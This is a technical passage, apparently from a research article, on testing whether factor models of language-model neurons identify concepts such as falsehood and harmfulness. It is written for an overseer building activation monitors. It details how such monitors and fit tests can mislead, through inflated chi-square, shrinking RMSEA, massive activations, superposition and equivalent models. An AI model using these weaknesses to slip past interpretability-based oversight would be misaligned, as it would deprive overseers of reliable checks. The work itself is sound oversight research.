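An SAE can find concepts the overseer did not think of, and CFA can then test how those concepts group together. The overseer would start by training several SAEs with different seeds and keeping the entries that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues did something similar. They pooled the entries of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the most reproducible entries. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

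Suppose the recurring entries include ones for invented quotations, wrong dates, arithmetic errors and impossible events. The overseer might group the first three under a falsehood factor and assign the fourth to a separate impossibility factor, along with other entries that measure it. SAE training does not test this grouping, but a CFA on new prompts can. CFA also makes feature splitting less of a problem. If a larger dictionary has separate entries for wrong birth dates and wrong battle dates, the concept model predicts that both load on falsehood.

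The overseer should average each entry's activity over texts that can contain several kinds of falsehood, or could instead record only whether each entry was active. The second option suits the way Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate correlated features for their benchmark. They draw correlated normal variables from a model with 25 factors, and each feature can become active only when its variable exceeds a threshold. An overseer could work backwards with tetrachoric correlations, which estimate the correlation between two such hidden variables from yes-or-no data.

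SAE entries also share noise, because the encoder computes them all from the same activations. If two encoder rows have a cosine similarity of 0.3, independent noise of equal size in every neuron will make their outputs correlate at 0.3 before σ is applied, even if they share no concept. The overseer can compute these overlaps from the encoder and allow a residual covariance for the affected pairs before looking at the fit. It can instead use the SAE only to suggest concepts and then test them on neurons.

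A useful control is to repeat the analysis with one of Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs, keeping the same number of entries per concept. If the concept model fits those entries just as well, its fit does not depend on the directions the ordinary SAE learned.

For concepts in the unstable part of the dictionary, training with different seeds may recover the same subspace but different axes. The overseer can then use the concept model's zero loadings on neurons to choose the axes, but only the zeros beyond those needed for that choice can be used to test the concepts.

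All of this depends on keeping the exploratory and confirmatory stages apart. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve differential equations, did this strictly. It wrote its predictions, thresholds and scoring rules into the analysis code, and stored a timestamped fingerprint of that code before training any network on the equations reserved for the test. The code then scored the results automatically. An overseer could do the same with the grouping of entries, the fit cutoffs and the rival concept models before recording any activations from the new prompts.

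## What breaks as the number of variables and concepts grows

The worked examples so far had eight neurons and two or three concepts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, and each of the 32 layers has 14,336 neurons. The factor model's equations still hold at that size, but several tools for testing it stop working, sometimes without visible sign.

### Eight million covariances

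With 4,096 measured variables, the table S holds 4,096 variances and 8,386,560 covariances, or 8,390,656 numbers in total. Suppose the concept model has 100 concepts and assigns each variable to one of them. It estimates 4,096 loadings, 4,096 unique variances and 4,950 factor correlations, which leaves about 8.38 million degrees of freedom. A model that makes so many predictions is easy to refute with data.

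Finding out why a concept model failed is harder. Each of the 8,386,560 pairs of variables has a possible residual covariance with its own modification index. Even if the concept model is exactly right, about 8,400 of these indices will pass a significance threshold of 0.001 by chance. The Bonferroni correction removes most of these false alarms by raising the cutoff for an index to about 34, compared with 3.84 for a single test. It increases the number of prompts needed only moderately, from about 3,100 to about 17,700 for an 80% chance of detecting a residual correlation of 0.05. But even if only one pair in a thousand has a real residual covariance, the overseer still has to make sense of about 8,400 pairs.

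With too few prompts, the overseer cannot compute chi-square. The covariance table S, computed from N prompts, has rank at most N − 1. With 1,000 prompts, at least 3,097 independent weighted sums of the 4,096 variables show no variance in the sample, even if they would vary on new prompts. The determinant of S is then zero, so ln|S| in the discrepancy F has no finite value. He, Wang and Xu (2020), in *A Note on the Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Exploratory Factor Analysis*, give the minimum sample size as one more than the number of variables, which is 4,097 here.

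Slightly more prompts than the minimum are not enough for a good estimate. If the variables are uncorrelated and have variance 1, every weighted sum whose squared weights add up to 1 also has variance 1. But in a sample of 8,192 independent prompts, the variances of these sums range from about 0.09 to 2.9, and with 100,000 they still range from 0.64 to 1.45.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle for one layer. Peeters notes that the computation required by the usual maximum likelihood methods grows with the cube of the number of variables. For 4,096 variables, inverting Σ once takes roughly 70 billion operations, which a modern processor can do in seconds. Including all the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B would give 458,752 variables. S would then fill about 840 gigabytes, and each inversion would take 1.4 million times as long.

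Peeters proposes a procedure that needs less computation. The amount is proportional to the number of factors times the number of prompts times the number of variables. The procedure works with fewer prompts than variables and does not require normally distributed data. However, it estimates every loading freely, so it cannot test whether the loadings that a concept model fixes at zero are actually zero.

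### Correct models that fail the chi-square test

A chi-square variable with many degrees of freedom varies little relative to its average. If 100 variables are uncorrelated and the model correctly specifies no correlations, the statistic should average 4,950 with a standard deviation of about 99, or 2% of the average. With 1,000 cases, the actual statistic is about 3.5% too large. That small bias is 1.8 standard deviations, so the test rejects the correct model more than half the time.

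Bartlett's correction multiplies the statistic by a number slightly below 1. For an exploratory model with m factors, the number is

1 − (2p + 5 + 4m) / (6(N − 1))

He and colleagues prove that the uncorrected test is reliable only if the number of variables, p, is small compared with √N, where N is the sample size, and the corrected test only if p is small compared with N^(2/3). They prove this for models with no factors or with known loadings, but expect similar limits when the number of factors is fixed and the estimates are accurate.

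The table shows approximately how often the test, at the 5% level and with 100,000 prompts, would reject a correct model of uncorrelated, normally distributed variables.

| Variables | Without correction | With Bartlett's correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5% |
| 500 | 11% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 5% |
| 4,096 | 100% | 7% |

The uncorrected test of model fit can reject correct confirmatory models too often even with fewer than 50 variables. Herzog, Boomsma and Reinecke (2007), in *The Model-Size Effect on Traditional and Modified Tests of Covariance Structures*, simulated models with 4 to 16 factors and three variables per factor. Even with normally distributed data, the test rejected correct models up to 70% of the time. They recommend a correction by Swain for large models. Shi, Lee and Terry (2018) found that the number of variables and the number of free parameters each affect the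 error rate, so the degrees of freedom alone do not predict it. In their comparison, a correction by Yuan, Tian and Yanagihara generally worked best. The largest model that Herzog and colleagues tested had 48 variables, so applying any of these corrections to thousands of neurons is an extrapolation.

Recording more neurons per concept reduces convergence failures and improper solutions but inflates chi-square, according to the research that Jackson, Voth and Frey (2013) review.

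More prompts reduce the bias, but they also make the test more sensitive to trivial errors. In an example from *A New Fit Assessment Framework for Common Factor Models Using Generalized Residuals* (2024), the test clearly rejected a model with 744 cases, although the CFI was 0.97 and the RMSEA was 0.05.

With 4,096 variables and 100,000 prompts, even a perfectly corrected test would reject a model about half the time if 27 of the 8.4 million pairs of variables had a residual correlation of 0.05.

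### Fit indices change with the number of neurons

Fit indices also depend on the number of variables in the factor model. Shi, Lee and Maydeu-Olivares (2019) found in *Understanding the Model Size Effect on SEM Fit Indices* that, with unlimited data, adding variables lowered the RMSEA whatever the error in the model. The effect on the CFI and TLI depended on the kind of error.

The table shows how far the RMSEA can fall for the model that merges falsehood and harmfulness when each concept has more neurons. As before, all loadings are 0.7 and the true factor correlation is 0.3. The values are for unlimited data.

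| Neurons | RMSEA | CFI | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.217 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| 40 | 0.109 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 0.037 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 4,096 | 0.012 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

The model is wrong in the same way in every row, but with about 150 or more neurons its RMSEA falls below 0.06, the usual cutoff for good fit. The RMSEA depends on the discrepancy F divided by the degrees of freedom. F grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, but the degrees of freedom grow with the square of that number, so the RMSEA shrinks. An overseer who tests a whole layer and reports only the RMSEA could therefore accept almost any concept model.

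The CFI can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a correct model appear to fit badly. Shi and colleagues found that in finite samples all three indices tended to show worse fit than they would with unlimited data, especially with few cases, many variables and low loadings. Suppose the two-concept model is exactly right for 4,096 neurons with loadings of 0.3, and the overseer uses 5,000 prompts. The bias in chi-square then gives the correct model a CFI of about 0.30, although its RMSEA is only 0.010. With 100,000 prompts the CFI would be above 0.99. This is one more reason to simulate cutoffs for the specific model being tested.

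### Extreme activations

Heavy-tailed activations add to these problems. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) reports a kurtosis of 271 at layer 11 of a transformer, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. The top 1% of coordinates accounted for 55% of the sum of squared activations. If the kurtosis was computed over all coordinates together, some of it comes from differences in scale between coordinates, which standardising each coordinate removes.

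Some extreme values occur only at particular tokens. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) searched 24 models for "massive activations", which exceed 100 and are also more than 1,000 times the median for the same token. They found them in 20 models. The largest was about 696,000, in Gemma 3 27B, at a token where the median was 31. In 22 of the 24 models, the most extreme value was in the residual stream.

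According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), massive activations are concentrated in a few coordinates at a single token position and barely change from one input to another. They therefore don't distort the factor analysis if every row of the data comes from other positions. But suppose one row in a thousand comes from that position, and two coordinates that are uncorrelated elsewhere, each with a standard deviation of 1, both jump to 1,000 there. Their correlation across all rows is then 0.999, and the factor analysis will return a strong factor that has nothing to do with the content of the prompts.

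*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two principal components explained 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with large activations there. Models without such extremes, such as Llama 3 8B, needed hundreds of components. An overseer should exclude the special positions and check that no factor depends on only a few rows.

Ordinary heavy tails require a robust version of the test. In a simulation with 87 degrees of freedom, *Enhancing Model Fit Evaluation in SEM* (2023) found that one such version, the Satorra–Bentler test, was stable at nearly all sample sizes. Another option, fully distribution-free estimation, uses a table of how each pair of sample covariances varies together. For 4,096 variables, that table has about 35 trillion distinct entries, too many to estimate. The simulation described earlier, which transforms the real activations and resamples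 them, avoids this table but requires refitting the model many times.

### More concepts than dimensions

Under Steiger's rule of thumb, an exploratory factor model of 4,096 variables can have at most 4,005 factors, because one more would make its degrees of freedom negative. Psychometricians call this limit the Ledermann bound. Peeters assumes a stricter limit of fewer than half as many factors as variables, which allows at most 2,047.

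Superposition conflicts with this limit because it would let a network represent more concepts than it has dimensions. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined transcoders, which learn to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input, for one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The transcoders' dictionaries had between 32,000 and one million entries, while the model's residual stream has 2,560 coordinates. Most entries of the largest dictionary did not recur in a second training run, but about 22,000 did, which is more than eight times the number of coordinates.

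About half of these 22,000 entries closely matched a single neuron, so the neurons already represent many of the recurring features. But the neurons did poorly on very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the dictionary entry and the neuron that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases, then checked whether the text that most activated each one contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the phrases with dictionary entries and for almost none with neurons. An overseer is therefore unlikely to find an anchor neuron for a concept that narrow.

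Sparse loadings relax the Ledermann bound considerably if the overseer knows which loadings are zero. Suppose there are 65,536 uncorrelated concepts, each affecting three neurons, and no two neurons share more than one concept. Each of the 4,096 neurons loads on 48 concepts on average. The model has 196,608 loadings and 4,096 unique variances to estimate, far fewer than the 8.39 million numbers in S.

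The covariances also determine the loadings. If a concept affects neurons 1, 2 and 3, then σ₁₂ = λ₁λ₂, and likewise for the other two pairs, so

λ₁² = σ₁₂σ₁₃/σ₂₃

This construction could fit roughly 2.8 million concepts into 4,096 neurons, because that is how many groups of three neurons can be formed, no two of which share a pair.

The construction depends on strong assumptions. If the concepts may correlate, there are 2.1 billion factor correlations to estimate, so the overseer would have to fix nearly all of them at zero. The overseer also needs a basis other than fit for choosing which loadings are zero. *Cover It Up! Bipartite Graphs Uncover Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (2022) cites a 1950 result by Reiersøl that once a factor model fits with some number of factors, infinitely many solutions exist with more factors. According to the same paper, zeros in the wrong places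 can allow more than one solution for the unique variances. In the residual stream, where superposition would spread each concept over many coordinates, there may be few zero loadings to use.

Even a correct model with known loadings could not recover the concepts' values on each input. For uncorrelated factors, the values of ρ² (the squared correlation between a factor and its best linear estimate) add up to

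p − tr(ΨΣ⁻¹)

which is less than p. With 65,536 concepts and 4,096 neurons, the average ρ² is therefore below 1/16, too low for a monitor. Sparse autoencoders can do better because they assume that only a few concepts are active at once, and their encoders are non-linear. CFA might verify the overall structure of a network with heavy superposition, but it could not tell the overseer which concepts are present in a given prompt.

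### Concepts that a linear model misses

The factor model assumes that each concept has a constant effect on a neuron's activation, regardless of which other concepts are present. Neurons in current language models are often built in a way that violates this assumption. In a gated MLP block, each neuron computes two values from its input, u and g. Its activation is u multiplied by a gate value, which is close to zero when g is strongly negative and close to g when g is large.

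Suppose u measures whether a claim is false and g measures whether the text is a news report. If both are independent and normally distributed, and the gate is zero for negative g, the activation has a correlation of 0.56 with falsehood and 0 with news. A linear model would label this a falsehood neuron and miss the role of news, although falsehood affects the neuron only in news reports. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes this kind of dependence on context as a general obstacle to reading networks neuron by neuron.

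An overseer can detect the problem by fitting the model separately to different kinds of text, but only if they think to separate the kinds that differ. In the example, the correlation with falsehood is 0.80 within news reports and 0 elsewhere. Psychometricians make the same comparison between groups of people and call it a test of measurement invariance.

The gate also explains why positive and negative activations may need separate columns. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that at high activations, a neuron's positive side responds to the sum of its two input directions and its negative side to their difference. The sum and difference are roughly at right angles, so the two sides can detect unrelated things.

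Other concepts need more than one dimension. For example, a network could represent the days of the week as seven points on a circle. If each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the current day and the neuron's preferred position, two factors fit the covariances perfectly. The overseer would see two uncorrelated factors, perhaps "early rather than late in the week" and "midweek rather than weekend", even though the network has a single concept. Any rotation of the two factors would fit equally well. The overseer could discover the circle by plotting the factor scores, but not from the fit indices.

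If each of seven neurons responds only to a different day of the week, and the days are equally common, every pair of neurons correlates at −1/6. A single factor cannot produce this pattern, because the product of the three correlations among any three neurons would have to be positive, and here it is negative. A model with a single factor for "day of the week" would therefore fail even though all seven neurons represent the day.

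A curved response to one concept can make it look as though the model is missing another. Suppose several neurons respond to both very low and very high confidence, so that their activations follow the square of a confidence factor. If confidence is distributed symmetrically, these neurons correlate with one another but not with neurons whose activations rise steadily with confidence. The analysis then needs an extra factor, which the overseer might interpret as a separate concept. Fitting a separate model in each region of activation space, as mixtures of factor analysers do, reduces the problem because a short piece of a curve is nearly straight.

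### More certain scores, less practical restrictions

Adding neurons also makes factor scores better determined. If 100 concepts share 4,096 neurons equally, each has about 41. With loadings of 0.3, ρ² is 0.80, about the same as for four neurons with loadings of 0.7. Peeters shows that as the number of variables grows, the distribution of the best linear estimates also approaches the true distribution of the factors, even if the activations are not normally distributed.

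Writing out the confirmatory model becomes impractical. With 4,096 variables and 100 concepts there are 409,600 possible loadings, and an overseer who spent ten seconds on each would need 28 forty-hour weeks. Peeters would therefore drop the division between exploratory and confirmatory analysis in high dimensions and estimate the loadings freely. But this no longer tests the concept model, so an overseer who needs the test has to find a way to keep the restrictions manageable.

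Peeters also suggests a check that the overseer can make before specifying any restrictions. When a factor model with a diagonal Ψ determines its factors well, the inverse of the correlation matrix is nearly diagonal. If the inverse for the recorded neurons has many large off-diagonal entries, no such model describes them, whatever its zero pattern. A nearly diagonal inverse doesn't show that the factor model is right, since uncorrelated neurons would also produce one.

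### Testing a small part of the model

The most reliable remedy is to test a small domain. Five concepts with eight neurons each give 40 variables and 730 degrees of freedom. With 10,000 independent prompts, the bias in chi-square is negligible, and a person can read through the residual covariances.

A failure in a small domain also counts against the full concept model. Removing neurons from a factor model leaves the equations for the remaining neurons unchanged, so if the full model is correct, every part of it must be correct. This inference requires the small model to keep every concept that affects the chosen neurons, including concepts from outside the domain. A full model can still be wrong even if a small part of it fits.

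To cover more of the model, the overseer can test many subsets of neurons, as *AI Cartography* did with benchmark questions. Random subsets would not work well, because if there are 100 concepts, a random 40 of the 4,096 neurons contain fewer than one neuron per concept on average. Drawing five concepts at a time and taking eight neurons for each would work better. There are 4,950 pairs of concepts and each subset covers ten, so testing every pair together requires at least 495 subsets. About 25 of them would fail by chance at the 5% level even if the hypothesised structure were correct.

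Testing neurons in subsets can miss a concept that affects many neurons but only a few in each subset. The tetrad condition needs four affected neurons in the same analysis, so the overseer should also test suspicious neurons from different subsets together.

### Softer restrictions

Regularised CFA keeps more variables but replaces strict zeros with a penalty on unexpected loadings. A neuron can then have a small cross-loading without making the whole model fail. Peeters warns that penalties that push loadings to exactly zero also suppress some of the signal.

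When there are too few prompts, a related technique shrinks all the sample correlations towards zero, which makes their matrix S invertible. Shrinking by 10%, for example, turns 0.49 into 0.44. The ordinary chi-square distribution no longer applies after either change, so the overseer would have to judge the fit by simulation or on new prompts.

Bayesian CFA expresses the same idea as a prior distribution. The overseer might say that each unexpected loading is probably within 0.2 of zero, which corresponds to a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100,000 prompts, the data will usually outweigh this prior wherever they are informative. They cannot distinguish between rotations, so the prior will mainly affect which rotation is selected. As with freely estimated loadings, the overseer has to decide beforehand how large an unexpected loading may be.

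The evidence on Bayesian fit measures comes from small models. The simulation study *Probing beyond* examined the effect of model size with three and six factors and samples of 200 and 500. In a related experiment, priors that conflicted with the true values caused correct models to be rejected too often in small samples. Peeters considers full Bayesian estimation impractical with hundreds of variables or more because the usual simulation methods are too slow. With a very large number of variables, Peeters expects faster approximations to take too long as well. Bayesian CFA therefore suits a small domain better than a whole layer.

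### Letting a language model propose the loadings

A language model could read descriptions of thousands of neurons and propose which concepts each should load on. Shabalin and Piotrowski did something similar on a small scale when they looked for neurons involved in distress in Gemma 3 27B. They gathered candidate neurons from the network's computation, then used Claude Haiku to keep those whose activations were recognisably connected to distress or apology. They did not test whether the selected neurons form a factor.

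At full scale, even a low error rate would produce many false loadings. If each of 4,096 neurons loads on exactly one of 100 concepts, 405,504 of the possible loadings are zero. A language model that misclassified 1% of these as real would propose about 4,055 false loadings, almost as many as the 4,096 true ones. Asking it to choose the single best concept for each neuron would avoid most of these errors, but would also leave out real cross-loadings.

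The descriptions may cover only part of what a neuron does. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder entries, but weaker activations were noticeably harder to interpret. A pattern based on the strongest examples could therefore fail unless the overseer sets weak activations to zero, as suggested earlier.

These errors are tolerable if the overseer treats the proposals as hypotheses and applies the same safeguards as for groupings suggested by a sparse autoencoder. For a small domain, a person can also check each proposed loading before the test.

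## Checking whether a fitting model describes what the network uses

Even if the two-concept model fits new prompts well, and better than rival models do, the overseer doesn't know whether the network computes anything that corresponds to the two factors, or uses them to produce its answers. Quite different mechanisms can produce the same correlations, and telling them apart requires evidence from outside the original table of activations.

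### Different causes, same correlations

In the eight-neuron example, the factors for falsehood and harmfulness correlate at 0.3. Falsehood may affect harmfulness, perhaps because the network treats false claims as more harmful. The effect could also run the other way, or a third quantity could affect both. All three models imply the same 28 correlations between neurons, so testing more prompts cannot show which is right. Psychometricians call such models equivalent. *Shame for disrespecting evidence* uses the phrase "fit-equivalent but causally-different" instead.

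MacCallum and colleagues examined 53 published applications of covariance models and found that equivalent models routinely existed, often in large numbers, but researchers almost never considered them. Bentler and Satorra propose a simple check for equivalence, which is to fit one model and then fit the second to the covariances the first implies. If the second model reproduces those covariances exactly and has the same degrees of freedom, the two are equivalent, at least near those parameter values. An overseer can run this check with guessed loadings before recording any activations. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* also describes nearly equivalent models, whose implied covariances differ so little that they are hard to distinguish in a finite sample.

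Some alternative models have no common factor. Godfrey Thomson proposed one in 1916 as a rival to Spearman's general intelligence. In a version for neurons, each of four neurons adds up a random 49% of a large pool of small, independent inputs. Any two neurons then share about 49% of their inputs, so they correlate at about 0.49. A single factor with loadings of 0.7 fits these correlations, although no single quantity drives the neurons.

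The common cause can also lie in the prompts. For example, neurons 1 to 4 might each detect a different word: "miracle", "secret", "cure" or "doctors". Half the prompts are false, and their author used each word in 85% of the false prompts and 15% of the true ones, independently of the other words. Each neuron then correlates with falsehood at 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, and any two neurons correlate at 0.49. These values match the original example, so the model fits perfectly even though this network only detects words.

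### Two concepts that look like one, and one that looks like two

A single factor can fit data produced by two concepts that affect each other. VanderWeele and Batty (2020), in *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects*, study factors whose new values each depend on the old values of all of them. They prove that if two factors affect each other and the process converges, one factor will eventually be enough to fit data from a single time point. Their example is anxiety and depression. Factor analyses of questionnaires often find one general factor of distress, but long-term studies suggest that each condition makes the other more likely, so two distinct conditions could be producing the single factor.

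In a network, successive layers could play the role of time. If falsehood and harmfulness start out uncorrelated with equal variances, and each layer moves each of them a fifth of the way towards the other, they correlate at 0.47 after one layer, 0.91 after three and 0.99 after five. The proof assumes that new disturbances die out, which may not hold in a network, because any layer can add new information. An overseer has an advantage over most psychologists, because recording activations for the same prompts at earlier layers can show whether the two concepts were once separate.

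A two-factor model can also fit well when the variables all measure one quantity. In *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis*, VanderWeele simulated 1,000 cases of six such variables, each with a loading of 0.9. Three had their low values cut off just below the average, so they varied almost only when the quantity was high. The other three had their high values cut off just above the average, so they varied almost only when it was low. The chi-square test overwhelmingly rejected a single factor, while a two-factor model fitted well (p = 0.88). Many activation functions cut off a neuron's negative values in much the same way. A set of neurons in which some fire when a claim seems false and others fire when it seems true could therefore produce two factors, even if they all read the same direction in the residual stream.

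VanderWeele concludes that factor analysis finds groups of variables that vary together, and that they may do so because they share meaning, are causally related, or measure the same part of a range.

### Are factors real common causes?

A realist about factors takes good fit as evidence that a real quantity underlies the measured variables. This inference rests on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle of the common cause, which holds that correlated things should share some causal structure that explains the correlation. Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, argues that factor analysis incorporates this principle because it looks for factors that leave the measured variables uncorrelated once the factors are held fixed.

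Johnson therefore sees factor analysis as a form of inference to the best explanation. Factor scores remain uncertain because part of each factor is unrelated to the measured variables. For prediction alone, it would be better to drop that part and keep the best linear estimate. A researcher who keeps it accepts a lower likelihood in order to explain the correlations.

Sceptics can object that the unrelated part is arbitrary. The philosopher John Norton argues that if any two scientific theories differ only in structure that doesn't affect the observations, that structure represents nothing physical. The unrelated part of a factor would then be a fiction. Johnson replies that the model needs it. The earlier count of dimensions shows that no weighted sum of the activations can be the common factor. Anyone who drops the unrelated part has to give up one of the model's empirical claims, and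 that claim may be true.

Norton also suggests that if we can show that two theories are observationally equivalent, they are probably very similar. Johnson points out that two factors that fit equally well can be negatively correlated, as in the earlier table of factor scores.

Johnson's reply shows that the model requires the extra part, but not that the model is true. In a network, the overseer can check whether it is true more directly. If the falsehood factor is real, some quantity computed before neurons 1 to 4, such as a direction in the residual stream, should account for their correlations. The overseer can look for such a direction and check whether the four neurons become uncorrelated among prompts with the same value on it. This search should fail in the example of the four word detectors. Even if a search succeeds, later layers may not use the direction.

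The realist reading has another testable consequence. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, distinguish the claim that one factor explains the correlations from the stronger claim that the factor alone links the measured variables to everything else. Good fit supports only the weaker claim. If the stronger one is true, then for any other variable Z and any two neurons i and j that load only on this factor,

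[E(xᵢ | Z = 1) − E(xᵢ | Z = 0)] / λᵢ = [E(xⱼ | Z = 1) − E(xⱼ | Z = 0)] / λⱼ

where E(xᵢ | Z = 1) is neuron i's average activation when Z is 1. The averages must shift in proportion to the loadings. For example, let Z record whether a prompt is in French. Neurons 1 to 4 all have loadings of 0.7, so French must shift them all equally. If it raises neuron 1 by 0.35 and leaves neuron 2 unchanged, it reaches neuron 1 by some other route.

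This test rejected a single underlying cause for a widely used life satisfaction questionnaire (chi-square 57.25, 4 degrees of freedom), even though its five items appear to measure a single factor. VanderWeele compared answers to the items with deaths over four years among 12,998 older Americans. People who agreed with "I am satisfied with my life" had 0.72 times the risk of dying, while the ratio for "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing" was 0.98.

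The stronger claim also requires that the measured variables have no effects of their own. Neurons do have such effects, because each one adds its own vector to the residual stream, so the test will probably fail if Z is the network's answer. Properties of the prompt, such as its language or length, are better choices for Z.

### Planted structures

An overseer can first check the method on data with a known structure. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, did this for a different method, which splits a word's average representation in a grammatical class into a part for the word, a part for the class, and an interaction specific to the combination, such as "walk" used as a verb. They built artificial activations from known values of each part, without training a network, and ran the analysis 252,000 times, varying the numbers of words, dimensions and observations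 and the amount of noise.

The table shows how well the method recovered the interaction's share of the structure, with 24 observations per combination and at least 768 dimensions.

| Planted share | Median measured share | Runs that detected an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000 | 5% |
| 0.100 | 0.1007 | 100% |
| 0.200 | 0.2030 | 100% |
| 0.500 | 0.5025 | 100% |

The check also showed that the method often misses overlap between the word and class directions when there are few dimensions. When the researchers made these directions overlap, the method detected it in 89% of runs with 2,048 dimensions but in only 9% of runs with eight.

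These runs validate that method, not CFA, but an overseer could use the same design to test CFA. To plant a concept in real activations, the overseer gives each prompt a random value z with mean 0 and variance 1. For each of four neurons, they multiply the standardised activation by 0.714 and add 0.7z. Each neuron still has a variance of 1 but now has a loading of 0.7 on the planted concept. The overseer then runs the whole procedure, including the choice of neurons, and checks whether it recovers the concept. They should also plant structures that contradict the concept model and check that the test rejects them.

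Planting a structure in the training data is less conclusive, because the network may learn something else. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages. Even when a language contained no interaction, networks with a non-linear activation function formed a small one, which the method detected in 45% of runs. A factor model that does not match the structure planted in the training data may therefore still describe the network correctly.

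Interactions also violate CFA's assumption that effects are constant. In the deepest layers of six pretrained language models, Houghton and colleagues found that the interaction made up 10% to 24% of the structure for nouns and verbs. Loadings estimated on one set of words may therefore not hold for another set.

### New prompts

New prompts would expose the four word detectors only if the wording changes. If the same person writes another thousand prompts with the same habits, the model will fit again. The overseer needs prompts by other authors, in other genres, or with the suspicious words balanced across true and false claims.

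A strict version of this check fixes the eight loadings and eight unique variances at their earlier estimates. The software then estimates only the variances of the two factors and their covariance, because these depend on the prompts. The model therefore has 33 degrees of freedom instead of 19. The overseer can also compare rival concept models on these prompts, as described earlier.

### Equal loadings across domains

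A concept model may fit both medical and geographical prompts while the neurons respond differently in each. The test of measurement invariance, mentioned earlier, can detect this. Invariance means that the same factor values produce the same pattern of measurements in every group. Averages matter here, so the model needs an extra term:

x = τ + Λξ + ε

The list τ (tau) holds the intercepts, the neurons' average activations when the factors are zero. Researchers usually test four levels, each adding a restriction to the one before.

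| Level | Must be equal in both domains | What the overseer can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Positions of the zero loadings | Which concepts affect which neurons |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Variances and covariances of the factors |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average values of the factors |
| Strict | Also the unique variances | Variances and covariances of the neurons, as effects of the factors |

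With eight neurons, two factors and two domains, metric invariance adds six degrees of freedom, because it sets each neuron's loading equal across domains but lets the two factor variances differ in the second domain. Scalar invariance adds another six, because it equates eight intercepts and frees two factor means. Strict invariance adds eight by equating the residual variances. If the loadings really are equal, imposing metric invariance raises chi-square by more than 12.6 in only 5% of samples. With 100,000 prompts, even tiny differences in the loadings will raise it by more than that.

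The comparison has to use covariances, not correlations. If falsehood varies less among the geographical prompts, with a factor variance of 0.25 instead of 1, two falsehood neurons with the usual loadings of 0.7 correlate at 0.19 instead of 0.49. Someone who standardised each domain separately would wrongly attribute the lower correlation to a change in the loadings rather than to the prompts.

A neuron can also pass at the metric level and fail at the scalar level. If medical vocabulary raises neuron 1's activation by 0.5 whether or not the claim is true, its intercept rises in the medical domain while its loading stays the same. A monitor with a fixed threshold would then flag too many true medical claims. This is again the condition of VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, with the domain as Z. If only one or two neurons fail, the overseer can let their intercepts differ and keep the rest equal,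 which psychometricians call partial invariance.

Invariance doesn't prove that the factor is the same in both domains. Johnson notes that two groups can have identical loadings and covariances while their factors differ, because the part of the factor unrelated to the measured variables can be different in each group.

### Layers and checkpoints

The overseer cannot apply the same test directly across layers, because neuron 1 in layer 10 has no counterpart in layer 11. Instead, the overseer can fit a separate model to each layer's neurons and compare the correlations between the factors. If the correlation between two concepts' factors rises from layer to layer on balanced prompts, that would suggest the network is combining the concepts.

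Checkpoints are saved copies of a network from different stages of training. Their neurons correspond, so all four levels apply. An overseer could compare checkpoints to find out whether fine-tuning has changed what a monitor measures. If the loadings change, the monitor needs recalibrating. If only the factor averages change, the network may be representing the same concepts more or less strongly.

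The standard test assumes that the groups are independent, but running the same prompts through both checkpoints gives paired data. The overseer can split the prompts at random between the checkpoints, or fit one model to both sets of activations and allow each neuron's unique part to correlate between checkpoints. Two networks trained from different random starting values have no matching neurons, so the overseer can compare only their factor structure.

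### Changing one factor

Interventions can distinguish models that fit equally well. The three explanations for the factor correlation of 0.3 make different predictions about what the overseer will see after raising one concept by one unit at an early layer and recording the neurons in later layers.

| Explanation | Effect of falsehood on neurons 5–8 | Effect of harmfulness on neurons 1–4 |
|---|---|---|
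| Falsehood affects harmfulness | 0.21 | 0 |
| Harmfulness affects falsehood | 0 | 0.21 |
| A third quantity, or the choice of prompts | 0 | 0 |

The value 0.21 is 0.3 × 0.7. Under every explanation, a concept's own neurons should rise by 0.7. If they rise by unequal amounts, the intervention affects them by some route other than the factor.

Removing a concept is a useful additional check. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) tested image models on 18 invented classes, each defined by a layout, a shape and a type of edge. They removed the direction that best separated one of these concepts, then checked whether the other concepts were still detectable and whether the model's labels changed as expected. The other concepts were still detectable, but it remained unclear whether the concepts caused the labels. An overseer could remove falsehood in the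 same way and check that harmfulness is still detectable.

Choosing the change is the difficult part. Researchers usually add a steering vector v to the residual stream, but different vectors can have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves this for small changes. Let J be the matrix of rates at which each output score changes with each activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the output.

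They also tested it on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B with five traits, including truthfulness and politeness. Adding a random vector at right angles to v changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations, which is below the usual limit for a negligible effect. They also compared vectors from two extraction methods. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores never differed by more than 0.26 standard deviations.

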